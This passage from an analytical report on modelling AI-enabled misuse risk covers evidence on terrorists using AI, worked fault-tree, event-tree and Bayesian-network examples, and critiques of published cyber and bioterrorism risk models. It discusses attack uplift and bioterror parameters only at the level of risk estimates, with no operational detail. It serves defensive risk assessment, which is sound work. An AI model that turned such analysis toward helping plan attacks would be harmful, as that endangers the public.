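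Some of this evidence is limited. Of the 28 studies of AI and terrorism in Houser and Dong's systematic review, only one mentioned how terrorists might benefit from easier access to information, and only in passing. The lack of findings about research and planning may mean that AI has little effect on them, or that few people have studied the question. Terrorists may also prefer simple weapons partly because the alternatives are difficult, and AI advice might reduce that difficulty.

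Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, expects larger effects. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, he argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and that access to information can overcome both. He reports that Islamic State has given its supporters a guide to AI tools and trained some of them in person, and that its operatives have asked AI systems for help with explosives. He also cites research that found Boko Haram, a Nigerian extremist group, using AI to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. American police described the Las Vegas vehicle bombing of January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

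These cases show that terrorists use AI for more than propaganda, but not that AI made them more capable. Brobst's historical comparison has a similar weakness. He attributes the difference between the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and the Boston Marathon bombing, which he says killed five, largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. But the Oklahoma City bombers acted in 1995, when far less information was available online than in 2013. Brobst says they learned partly from military training, so the difference may reflect practical experience more than access to information.

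Brobst writes mainly about conventional attacks. If AI advice helped an attacker kill 168 people instead of five, the attack would pass OpenAI's lower threshold of 50 deaths but not the higher one of thousands. So even if his argument is right about terrorism in general, it may be of little use for understanding catastrophes that kill thousands.

Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, took a position between the two. They thought that true weapons of mass destruction were probably beyond terrorists' reach except in a few scenarios, but that technology could change this dramatically. The expert consensus statement of April 2026 on biological misuse suggests that part of this change has begun.

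People disagree partly because they are asking about different groups. The history that sceptics cite is good evidence about the typical terrorist, who has simpler ways to kill and little reason to take up biology. It is weaker evidence about a group like Aum, which kept returning to biological weapons after repeated failures. Danzig and his colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette: "Many chambers in the gun prove to be harmless ..." (quoted in CNAS, 2011). If AI has no effect on 99 groups but enables the hundredth to cause a catastrophe, a study of typical groups will probably miss that effect.

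Investigators could settle more of the dispute by reconstructing what the attackers in an attempt already knew, what the AI system added and what finally stopped them. The sceptical case would weaken if attackers with little training began to get past steps that had defeated better-trained groups, and strengthen if they used AI extensively and still failed at those steps.

### Gaps in the historical evidence

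There are very few relevant cases. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons: Aum's programme and the 2001 anthrax letters. Even ten known failures would leave much uncertainty, because if each independent attempt had a 20% chance of success, there would be an 11% chance that all ten failed.

Other failures may have remained secret. The authorities did not notice Aum's biological releases in 1990. When neighbours complained about a foul smell during a later release, police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. If Aum had given up after these failures, they might never have become known. Groups that considered such weapons and dropped the idea are even harder to find, though they would provide the best evidence about restraint.

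The cases that become known are also a biased sample. Suppose ten careless groups and ten disciplined groups start weapons programmes. If the police discover eight of the careless groups and two of the disciplined ones, carelessness appears in 80% of known cases, although only half of all the groups were careless. An analyst would then overestimate how often attackers fail through their own mistakes. False reports make the record less reliable too. Governments and their opponents have long accused each other of using poison, and some supposed attacks turned out to be natural events.

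To reduce this bias, researchers can compare groups that pursued unconventional weapons with similar groups that never did. If most groups that pursued them had an authoritarian leader, that means little without knowing how common such leaders were in the other groups. Researchers can also record how each case came to light, because a plot that an informer revealed and one that failed in a laboratory are evidence of different obstacles.

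Even after these corrections, the evidence still comes from attackers who didn't have capable AI. Lessons about revenge, taboos and fear of arrest may carry over fairly well, because AI advice doesn't directly remove these motives and restraints, but lessons about what untrained people can't learn or troubleshoot are more likely to go out of date. An analyst can revisit each old case and ask which step AI advice would have helped with and what would have stopped the group next.

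## Arranging the factors in a causal model

To work out what would have stopped a group next, an analyst has to know which conditions an attack needs together and which can replace one another. A causal model records this, unlike a set of categories, because the analyst draws each factor, connects it to the others and marks how they combine. If she adds probabilities, she can also estimate how often an attack would succeed.

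Engineers developed the main kinds of causal model to analyse machines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. But attackers, unlike reactor parts, look for another route when something blocks them.

### Fault trees

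A **fault tree** is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes through AND and OR connections. The analyst writes the event at the top and asks what conditions would bring it about. She joins them with AND if all of them are needed, or with OR if any one is enough. She then does the same for each condition until she reaches basic events, which she doesn't want to break down further.

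In engineering, the basic events are mostly failures, such as a stuck valve. In a fault tree for misuse, the top event is the attacker's success, so the basic events are things that go right for him. Here is an invented tree for one attempt by one kind of attacker:

- **The attack succeeds** if he has all of these (AND):
  - **Skill**, from any of these sources (OR):
    - his own training: 0.05
    - a recruited expert: 0.05
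    - AI help: 0 at first, later 0.2
  - **Materials**: 0.3
  - **Escape from detection**: 0.4

If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities under an AND. For an OR, she multiplies the chances that each source is missing and subtracts the result from one. Without AI help, the calculation is:

P(skill) = 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975

P(success) = 0.0975 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0117, or about 1.2%

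If an AI system gives adequate help in one attempt out of five, the attacker's chance of having the skill rises to 27.8%, or 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8). The system might also help the attacker find a careless supplier, which would raise the chance of getting materials from 30% to 45%.

| Situation | Skill | Materials | Escape | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 9.75% | 30% | 40% | 1.2% |
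| AI helps with skill | 27.8% | 30% | 40% | 3.3% |
| AI helps with skill and materials | 27.8% | 45% | 40% | 5.0% |

An analyst who put AI in only one place in the tree would have stopped at 3.3%. Analysts should therefore check whether AI affects each basic event, including those that seem unrelated to knowledge.

The tree also shows a limit on how much AI can help attackers through skill alone. Even if AI gave every attacker the necessary skill, the chance of success would rise only to 12%, because attackers would still need to obtain materials and escape detection.

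The benefit of AI help also depends on the other sources of skill. If half the attackers had suitable training, instead of one in twenty, the chance of having skill would be 52.5% without AI and 62% with it. AI would then raise the success rate by less than a fifth, although the same system nearly triples it when only one in twenty attackers is trained.

### Minimal cut sets

A **minimal cut set** is a smallest combination of basic events that suffices for the top event. The tree has three:

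1. Own training, materials and escape from detection (0.6%)
2. A recruited expert, materials and escape from detection (0.6%)
3. AI help, materials and escape from detection (2.4%)

Materials and escape from detection appear in every set, so they are the necessary conditions. Each source of skill appears in only one set, so it is a contributing component. In a tree with hundreds of basic events, software can list the sets, and an analyst can find the necessary conditions by looking for events that appear in all of them.

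The sets also help analysts choose which combinations to quantify and block first, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends. In this tree, the set with AI help deserves the most attention once the AI system is available, though its probability would have been zero before then.

The three probabilities add up to 3.6%, slightly more than the correct 3.3%, because some attackers have more than one source of skill. The error can be much larger when routes share a step. If two routes share a step that works half the time, and each has one further step that works 90% of the time, each route succeeds 45% of the time. Treating them as independent gives a 70% chance that at least one works, but the correct figure is 49.5%. It can't exceed 50%, because both routes fail whenever the shared step fails. Murray and colleagues avoid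 this mistake by calculating shared steps once instead of combining the totals for whole routes.

Their method also distinguishes OR from CHOICE, which connects alternatives where taking one rules out the other. If an attacker can try two methods that work 30% and 20% of the time, he has a 44% chance that at least one works. If trying the first would expose him and end the attempt, he has to choose, and his chance is 30% at best.

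### Event trees

A fault tree has a single outcome at the top, which either happens or doesn't. An **event tree** starts from one event and follows what could happen next. At each step the analyst asks a question, usually a yes-or-no one, and draws a branch for each answer. Each path ends in an outcome with its own probability and severity.

Suppose the attack in the fault tree has succeeded, in the sense that the attacker has exposed people to something harmful. The death toll now depends on whether health services notice early and whether hospitals have room:

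| Noticed early? | Room in hospitals? | Probability of path | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (70%) | Yes (80%) | 56% | 20 |
| Yes (70%) | No (20%) | 14% | 200 |
| No (30%) | Yes (50%) | 15% | 600 |
| No (30%) | No (50%) | 15% | 1,500 |

If nobody notices early, more people fall ill and hospitals are less likely to have room. An event tree can easily represent this dependence, since each probability applies only to the path that leads to it.

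Touzet and colleagues note that analysts typically use fault trees and event trees together. Here the fault tree gives a 3.3% chance that an attempt succeeds with AI help, and the event tree gives a 15% chance that a successful attack kills more than 1,000 people, so about 0.5% of attempts would do so. If a catastrophe is defined as more than 50 deaths instead of more than 1,000, the share of successful attacks that are catastrophes rises from 15% to 44%. A bow-tie diagram, which safety planners use to place barriers, combines both trees in one picture.

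Event trees work best when the order of events matters or when the same event can lead to very different amounts of harm. But each new yes-or-no question can double the number of paths, so ten questions can produce 1,024, most of them of no interest.

### Attack chains and bottlenecks

An **attack chain** is a sequence of stages that an attacker must complete. It is equivalent to a fault tree with only AND gates, or to an event tree in which any failure ends the attack. Security teams like attack chains because they show where a defender could interrupt an attack.

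The best-known example is the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to carrying out the final objective. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, is more detailed.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied what AI changes about cyberattacks. They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, made by people in over 20 countries. The attempts did not necessarily succeed, so they are better evidence of where attackers want help than of where they get it. The researchers used these records and others of real incidents to choose seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware.

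They then looked for **bottlenecks**, defined by effort alone as phases that each take at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack. They asked ten security experts at Google how much effort a typical colleague, working without AI, would need to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks. The most common bottlenecks were studying the target and preparing the attack tools.

Finally, they proposed measuring how much AI reduces the resources these phases require. A test could compare how long a task takes, or how much expertise the user needs, with and without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues liken the approach to an inflation index, which tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods. Security researchers could similarly track the resources needed for a basket of attacks. Their March 2025 test results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model are out of date, but evaluators can repeat the method with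 any newer model.

Measuring the resources each phase of an attack takes shows why a large improvement in one phase may have little effect on the whole. If a phase takes 10% of the resources, an AI system that reduces this to zero saves only 10% of the total. Halving the resources needed for a phase that takes 50% saves 25%.

A phase can also become a bottleneck when AI makes another phase cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, and its four phases cost $50,000, $30,000, $12,000 and $8,000. The last phase is below the 10% threshold for a bottleneck. If AI cuts the cost of the first phase to $5,000, the whole attack costs $55,000 and the last phase accounts for nearly 15% of it. The last phase is now a bottleneck, even though it still costs $8,000. Analysts therefore need to repeat the analysis after each large gain in AI capability.

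Whether a phase crosses the 10% line also depends on how the analyst divides the phases. A phase that takes 18% of the resources is a bottleneck, but if the analyst splits it in half, each new phase takes 9% and neither is a bottleneck. With so few cases, a single case can also change the averages a lot. The mean cost of the final phase was $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds attack included and $16,500 without it.

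A more basic problem is that the step requiring the least effort may be the one that stops most attackers. In the invented case, the man spent all winter on his plan and a few minutes on his order to the supplier. An analyst who measured effort would identify planning as the bottleneck, although the order was the step that failed. Murray and colleagues prefer to work with probabilities, partly because comparing effort means converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. They consider the two approaches complementary. For mass-casualty attacks, an analyst should record both the effort each step takes and its probability of success, since an AI system may reduce the effort without making the step any more likely to work.

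### When factors depend on one another

The calculation of 1.2% assumed that skill, materials and escape from detection were independent. In reality, an organised group is likely to do better on all three than a lone attacker. Suppose half of all attempts come from each:

| | Organised groups | Lone attackers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 18% | 1.5% | 9.75% |
| Materials | 50% | 10% | 30% |
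| Escape from detection | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| All three | 5.4% | 0.03% | 2.7% |

The average for each factor is the same as in the fault tree without AI, but the success rate is 2.7% instead of 1.2%. Multiplying the averages underestimates the risk by more than half because the same people tend to have all the factors. In this example, the error is almost as large as the effect of adding AI help with skill to the original tree.

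Dependence can also make the risk smaller. If the attackers with suitable training were the same ones who could recruit an expert, the chance of having the skill without AI would be 5% instead of 9.75%, and the success rate would fall to 0.6%. Recruiting an expert may make detection more likely, because the expert might tell someone. A general instruction to "add a safety margin for dependence" is therefore of little use, and the analyst has to say which factors go together and why.

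AI is itself a source of dependence between factors. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others, so a single release can raise several probabilities at once. Most current risk models still assume that factors are independent, partly because modelling dependence takes more work. Five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45, and each pair might need an estimate.

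Repeated attempts also depend on one another. As Touzet and colleagues explain, an attacker whose first 100 attempts fail can apply what he learned to the next one. If each attempt has a fixed 1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success. If he instead learns enough to add one percentage point after each failure, the chance is about 43%.

### Bayesian networks

A **Bayesian network** is a diagram in which arrows run from factors to the other factors they influence, with a table of probabilities for each one. To build one, an analyst does three things:

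1. She draws a box for each factor.
2. She draws an arrow from each factor to those it directly influences.
3. For every box, she gives a probability for each combination of the factors that point to it.

For the example above, she would draw a box for the type of attacker, with arrows to skill, materials and escape from detection. The first two columns of the table supply the probabilities. The network then gives 2.7% because it calculates the result separately for groups and lone attackers before averaging.

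Analysts can also update a network with new evidence. Suppose the police learn that an unknown attacker has obtained materials. Groups obtain materials five times as often as lone attackers, so the chance that the attacker is part of a group rises from 50% to 83%. This in turn raises the chance that the attacker has the necessary skill from 9.75% to about 15%.

But handing materials to a randomly chosen attacker would leave his chance of being skilled at 9.75%. Learning that a factor is present differs from making it present, and Judea Pearl developed rules, known as the do-calculus, for calculating the effect of making it present. The rules work only if the arrows represent causes. An analyst who drew an arrow from materials to skill because the two occur together would wrongly conclude that stricter suppliers make attackers less skilled.

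The number of probabilities a Bayesian network needs grows quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no factor with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. An analyst can add a separate copy of each factor for every month or year, but this multiplies the number of estimates she needs. Where feedback is the main concern, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the parts of a system control one another.

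| Model | What it shows | When to prefer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Which combinations of factors suffice | Factors can replace one another | Shared causes are easy to miss |
| Event tree | What can follow from one event, and how bad it gets | Order or severity matters | The number of paths grows quickly |
| Attack chain | Where an attack could fail | Attacks follow a familiar sequence | It has no alternative routes |
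| Bayesian network | How factors influence one another and what new evidence implies | Factors share causes, or evidence keeps arriving | It needs many probabilities |

Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which model suits which AI risk. The models can also be combined. Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network as the main structure and place pieces of fault and event trees inside it. For a first model of misuse, a fault tree is usually the best choice, because building one requires the analyst to decide whether each factor is necessary or replaceable. The analyst can then add a common cause, such as the type of attacker, wherever factors are clearly correlated.

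### How finely to split a step

"Skill" in the invented tree could be one step or twenty. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, first separate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. The steps of the attack belong to the third part, which they split the most. Their rules can be put as follows:

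- **Stop when an expert can estimate the step**, provided the model already shows every way in which AI could affect it. "Has skill" is too broad if AI helps with planning but not with handling materials.
- **Leave out what is merely helpful.** Fast planning is only a facilitating factor, so it isn't a step. Its effect belongs in the chance of escaping detection.
- **Count each way of failing once.** If "obtains materials" already includes the supplier's licence check, another step called "avoids the supplier's suspicion" would count the same check twice.
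- **Avoid steps that send the attack down different paths.** After the refusal, the man turned to a substitute, which changed everything that followed. An analyst can model the use of a substitute as a separate scenario.
- **Don't split a step if choosing the parts adds more error than it removes.** This often happens when there are good records of how often a step succeeds but not of how.

Facilitating factors still affect the risk, so an analyst who removes them from the steps has to include them in a probability or in the number of attempts. Otherwise, an AI system that only saves time would appear to have no effect.

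Splitting factors into narrow steps shows how AI changes the risk and makes each step easier to match with a test of an AI system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks this way, using steps from MITRE ATT&CK. No single one of the four main parts accounted for most of the added risk across all nine models. A model made up only of attack steps would have missed the increases in attackers, attempts and damage.

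Too much detail, however, makes the estimate worse. Experts who estimate a narrow step may each imagine a different method, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that nobody would carry out. Small errors also build up. If an attack has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has a 35% chance, but if the experts are slightly too pessimistic and give each step 80%, the result is 11%. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can look accurate while depending on poorly supported guesses.

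### Do long chains understate the risk?

Each step in a chain multiplies the result by a number that is usually below one, so almost any attack looks unlikely if the analyst divides it into enough steps. A critic can object that real attackers try another method when one fails, and a chain with only one method per step leaves this out.

The objection is correct, and it matters more for longer chains. If each step in a ten-step chain works 70% of the time, the attack succeeds 2.8% of the time. But if each step also has an alternative that the analyst omitted, with an independent 40% chance of working, each step succeeds 82% of the time and the attack succeeds 13.7% of the time, almost five times as often. In a two-step chain, including the same alternatives would raise the estimate only from 49% to 67%.

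Defenders of these models can reply that dividing an attack into steps is sound, and that the fault lies in chaining the steps into a single route. The analyst can use an OR branch to add each alternative where it belongs, as the invented tree does for skill. She can also define a step broadly, so that an expert's estimate covers all the methods he knows.

This reply works for routes that somebody has thought of. For the others, modellers can add a "leak", a small probability that the attack succeeds by a route that isn't in the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't included every route, but set the leak to zero for simplicity. This simplification is considerable when the modelled risk is small. Adding a 1% leak to the invented tree raises the probability of success from 1.2% to 2.2% without AI, and from 3.3% to 4.3% with AI help on skill.

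The leak also changes how important AI appears. In the original tree, AI help made success 2.9 times as likely. With the leak, it makes success only twice as likely, because the unlisted routes are open with or without AI. So a model that omits routes can understate the total risk and exaggerate AI's relative effect. But AI may also open new routes. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can find paths to failure that no diagram contains. If AI help raised the leak from 1% to 3%, the chance of success with AI would be 6.2%, again 2.9 times the chance without it.

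Nobody can directly measure the leak, which is the probability that an attack succeeds by a route the model leaves out. An analyst has to guess its size, but she can try several values and check whether her conclusion changes. If a safeguard looks worthwhile with a leak of zero and also with one of 2%, the unknown routes don't affect the decision. If it looks worthwhile only at zero, the case for it depends on attackers having no other route.

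The critic's objection that omissions make the estimate too low applies to missing alternatives. A missing requirement makes the estimate too high, so an analyst who forgot that the man had to handle his materials properly would have overestimated his chances. OR branches can also make it too high, because a real attacker may have the time or money to try only one of the listed routes.

Jackson and colleagues think that many current models in effect give lower bounds, since their scenarios cover only part of the possible risk. They consider such models useful for finding the main routes and comparing countermeasures, but less suitable for showing that a risk is below a limit. Even comparisons of countermeasures need some caution. In the invented tree, cutting off materials prevents every attack, but with a 1% leak, one attempt in a hundred would still succeed.

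## Estimating how much each factor matters

A fault tree gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. To estimate the harm in a year, an analyst also needs to know how many people try, how often they try and how much damage a success does. Murray and colleagues multiply these four quantities:

Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

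Suppose ten people would carry out the attack in the invented tree, and each tries once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. Without AI, an attempt succeeds 1.2% of the time, and the event tree gives an average of 354 deaths per success. The expected harm is about 8 deaths a year, but most years would have no deaths because an attack would succeed roughly once every 43 years.

If AI's help with skills raises the chance of success to 3.3%, the expected harm rises to 24 deaths a year. If AI also draws in five more attackers and lets each attacker try 0.3 times a year, the expected harm more than doubles, to 53 deaths a year. Murray and colleagues keep actors and attempts separate because AI can both lead new people to attack and let existing attackers try more often.

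### From a test score to a risk estimate

After choosing a scenario and breaking it into steps, Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline from historical rates, incident reports and case studies. In their cyber models, baseline attackers have no AI that can solve even the easiest test task. A specialist reviews each baseline. To test whether one reviewer was reading critically, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he disputed all three. This is reassuring, but they tested only one person. A harder problem is that nobody has good records of how often each step fails, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often hide attacks.

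The next step is to choose **key risk indicators**, which are measurable signs, such as benchmark scores, that help estimate a quantity in the model. Experiments with human users give better evidence about real attacks, but each one applies to a particular AI system and soon goes out of date. Benchmarks are easy to repeat on every new system. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues use Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest tasks, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures how well an AI system deceives people, so for steps that depend on deception, the researchers extrapolate from technical tasks.

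No formula converts a benchmark score into a number of attackers or a chance of success, so the researchers use **expert elicitation**, a structured way of getting estimates from specialists. They ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI system could reliably solve. For each answer, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts first work alone, then discuss their reasons and revise their figures.

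Making these estimates takes a lot of work. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other scenarios, the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

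The last step is a **Monte Carlo simulation**, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave and multiplies the values together. Each round uses only one expert's answers, because mixing a pessimist's number of attackers with an optimist's chance of success could describe a world that neither expert believes in. The results form a range of possible annual harm. Murray and colleagues warn that this range probably understates the danger from very rare, very large losses, because it reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average loss and not how much individual losses vary.

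### What the cyber models found

The nine scenarios run from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by leading states. In seven of them, attackers using the best AI systems of October 2025 caused more expected harm than the baseline attackers. The estimates rose significantly again for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every benchmark task. Phishing by hobbyists showed the largest relative increase, although phishing depends heavily on deception, which the benchmarks don't test.

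For ransomware, the number of attackers and the number of successful attacks grew much more for small companies than for large ones. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in risk. The simulated experts' explanation was that more frequent attacks would attract the police and require infrastructure that attackers lack.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts said this was partly because the AI systems of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the method also caused part of the fall, because a few very large losses raised the baseline average, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges without those extremes. The average could therefore drop even where they expected AI to make little difference.

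Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, and the results depended heavily on whose estimates were used. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect, so their results may be too low.

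The human experts weren't consistent either. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's, but the correlation between range width and distance from the group varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert, apparently without noticing, estimated a value with AI at a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The experts' disagreements are more useful for now, because they show which quantities most need better evidence.

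To compare the four factors, the researchers used Shapley values, which divide a total among its contributors. In a model that only multiplies, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of AI's multiplier for that factor. In the invented example, AI multiplies success by 2.85 and the numbers of attackers and attempts by 1.5 each, which gives shares of 56%, 22% and 22%. Like other ways of dividing credit, these shares don't show how much harm a safeguard would prevent. Undoing AI's effect on success would prevent 77% of the added deaths, and undoing its effect on either of the others would prevent 39%.

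### Lone attackers and epidemics

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies similar reasoning to a single biological scenario. The report, from the research organisation GovAI, considers one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation and release a virus. An epidemic counts if it causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Righetti multiplies six parameters:

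1. The number of people with a given level of education and enough money
2. The share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
3. The share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police
4. The share who would try in a given year
5. The chance that a release grows into an epidemic
6. The number of deaths in such an epidemic

The first and fourth give the number of attempts a year, the second, third and fifth give the chance of success, and the last is the harm. He estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money. Arrows in the table mark values that change with AI.

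| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed in practice | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, he gives a release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, with 2.5 million deaths if it does.

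The AI column of his model assumes that AI systems have crossed two thresholds. The first is that, in a trial, AI enables an extra ten in every hundred STEM graduates to make a virus in a laboratory within three months. The second is that, in a study, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at seven out of nine. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

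Crossing the planning threshold doesn't change the third row. Righetti reasons that the few graduates who can already make a virus are unusually able, so they would also cope well with the practical obstacles. Adding the many more who could do it with AI would lower the group's average ability, but he assumes that better plans roughly make up for this.

| | Without AI | Both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
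| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The brackets give 90% ranges, and the figures with AI assume that nobody adds new safeguards. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, Righetti's estimates would rise to 1.3% and 52,000 deaths a year. US officials value a statistical life at about $8.75 million, so the 12,000 extra deaths a year from the first two thresholds come to roughly $100 billion annually.

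The reviewers were six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their medians are similar to Righetti's but mostly lower. This similarity is weak evidence that his figures are right, because the reviewers had read a draft with his estimates, which he acknowledges may have anchored their answers. In a larger survey, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters gave estimates without seeing his, and their answers to some questions differed by factors of hundreds or more.

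A group's medians can also be inconsistent with each other, because each can come from a different person. The six specialists' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. If epidemics became three times as likely and no less deadly, expected deaths should triple too.

### A row with the wrong label

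The body of Righetti's report defines the third parameter as the share who succeed, and estimates it at 65% for biology PhDs and 26% for the other groups. The results tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped" and give 67%, 26% and 26%, while the summary gives 67%, 33% and 33%. A reader who trusts the label in the summary would subtract these figures from 100% and conclude that PhDs succeed less often than graduates.

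Multiplying the parameters by hand shows which reading fits:

| How to read the row | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Body's figures, as success: 65%, 26%, 26% | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Summary's figures, as success: 67%, 33%, 33% | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Summary's figures, as failure, so success is 33%, 67%, 67% | 0.17% | 2.4% |
| Righetti's simulation | 0.15% | 1.05% |

The body's figures come closest to the published results, so the label is almost certainly a mistake. (One sentence in the body gives 50% for the less expert groups, but the table beside it uses 26%, and 50% would give almost 2% with AI.)

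The mistake is easy to miss because it barely changes the baseline. Reading the row as failure halves the estimated risk from PhDs and doubles it for the other groups, and without AI these two errors nearly cancel. With AI, most of the risk comes from the other groups, so the misreading makes the estimate far too high.

### Medians and averages

Hand multiplication doesn't exactly reproduce a simulation even when every label is right. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Each has a median of 10 and an average of 37. If a simulation repeatedly draws both factors and multiplies them, the median result is 100, but the average is 1,369 because a few results are very large. Someone who multiplied the averages by hand and compared the answer with the simulated median would wrongly suspect an error.

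Something similar happens with Righetti's estimate of deaths. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths works out at 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. His range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If the distribution is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median is 1 million and the average is about 2.7 million. His 2.5 million is therefore close to the average, whereas the 2,000 is the median of his simulations. Adding up the three groups and capping success rates at 100% can also make the simulated median differ from the product of typical values.

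The difference between the median and the average affects decisions, because "expected deaths" normally means an average. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, their averages are about four times the medians, or some 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 56,000 with it. A government comparing this risk with road accidents, where the average is well known, should use these higher figures, because the median leaves out most of the effect of the unlikely, very high-risk cases that are the main reason to worry.

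### What drives the increase

The experiment behind the first threshold would measure only one of the changes in Righetti's model, the extra STEM graduates who can make a virus. He also assumes that AI helps PhDs and other people, and that more people try once success looks easier. Making these changes one after another by hand, with the body's figures, shows how much each contributes:

| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic |
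|---|---|
| No AI | 0.16% |
| 11% of STEM graduates can make a virus, up from 1% | 0.47% |
| PhDs and others also become more able | 0.68% |
| Twice as many STEM graduates and others try | 1.13% |

The effect the trial would measure accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the assumption that more people would try, which a laboratory trial can't test. These shares depend on the order of the changes, since doubling the attempts without any gain in skill would raise the chance only from 0.16% to 0.20%. Extra motivation adds so much in the last row because the people it affects have become far more capable. Righetti's simulations show a similar pattern. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising the share who try to one per million leaves it below 33,000. With both changes, the median exceeds 100,000.

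Righetti rates the evidence for each parameter, and his ranges show how uncertain he is about its value:

| Parameter | Main basis | Evidence rating | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of STEM graduates | Education and income statistics | High | 4 |
| Their laboratory success | Expert surveys and earlier estimates | Low | 40 |
| Their practical success | Past plots and error rates in other fields | Medium | 7 |
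| Share of them who try | Rare past cases and comparisons with other violence | Low | 100 |
| Growth into an epidemic | Private conversations with experts | Low | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | Records of natural epidemics | High | 100 |

A factor can have a narrow range even when the evidence for it is poor. The chance that an outbreak grows into an epidemic has one of the narrowest ranges, but no public estimate supports it, and the survey answers fell into two clusters far apart. The range for deaths is wide despite good records, because natural epidemics differ greatly in size. More historical research would do little to narrow that range, whereas laboratory success is uncertain largely because few people have measured it.

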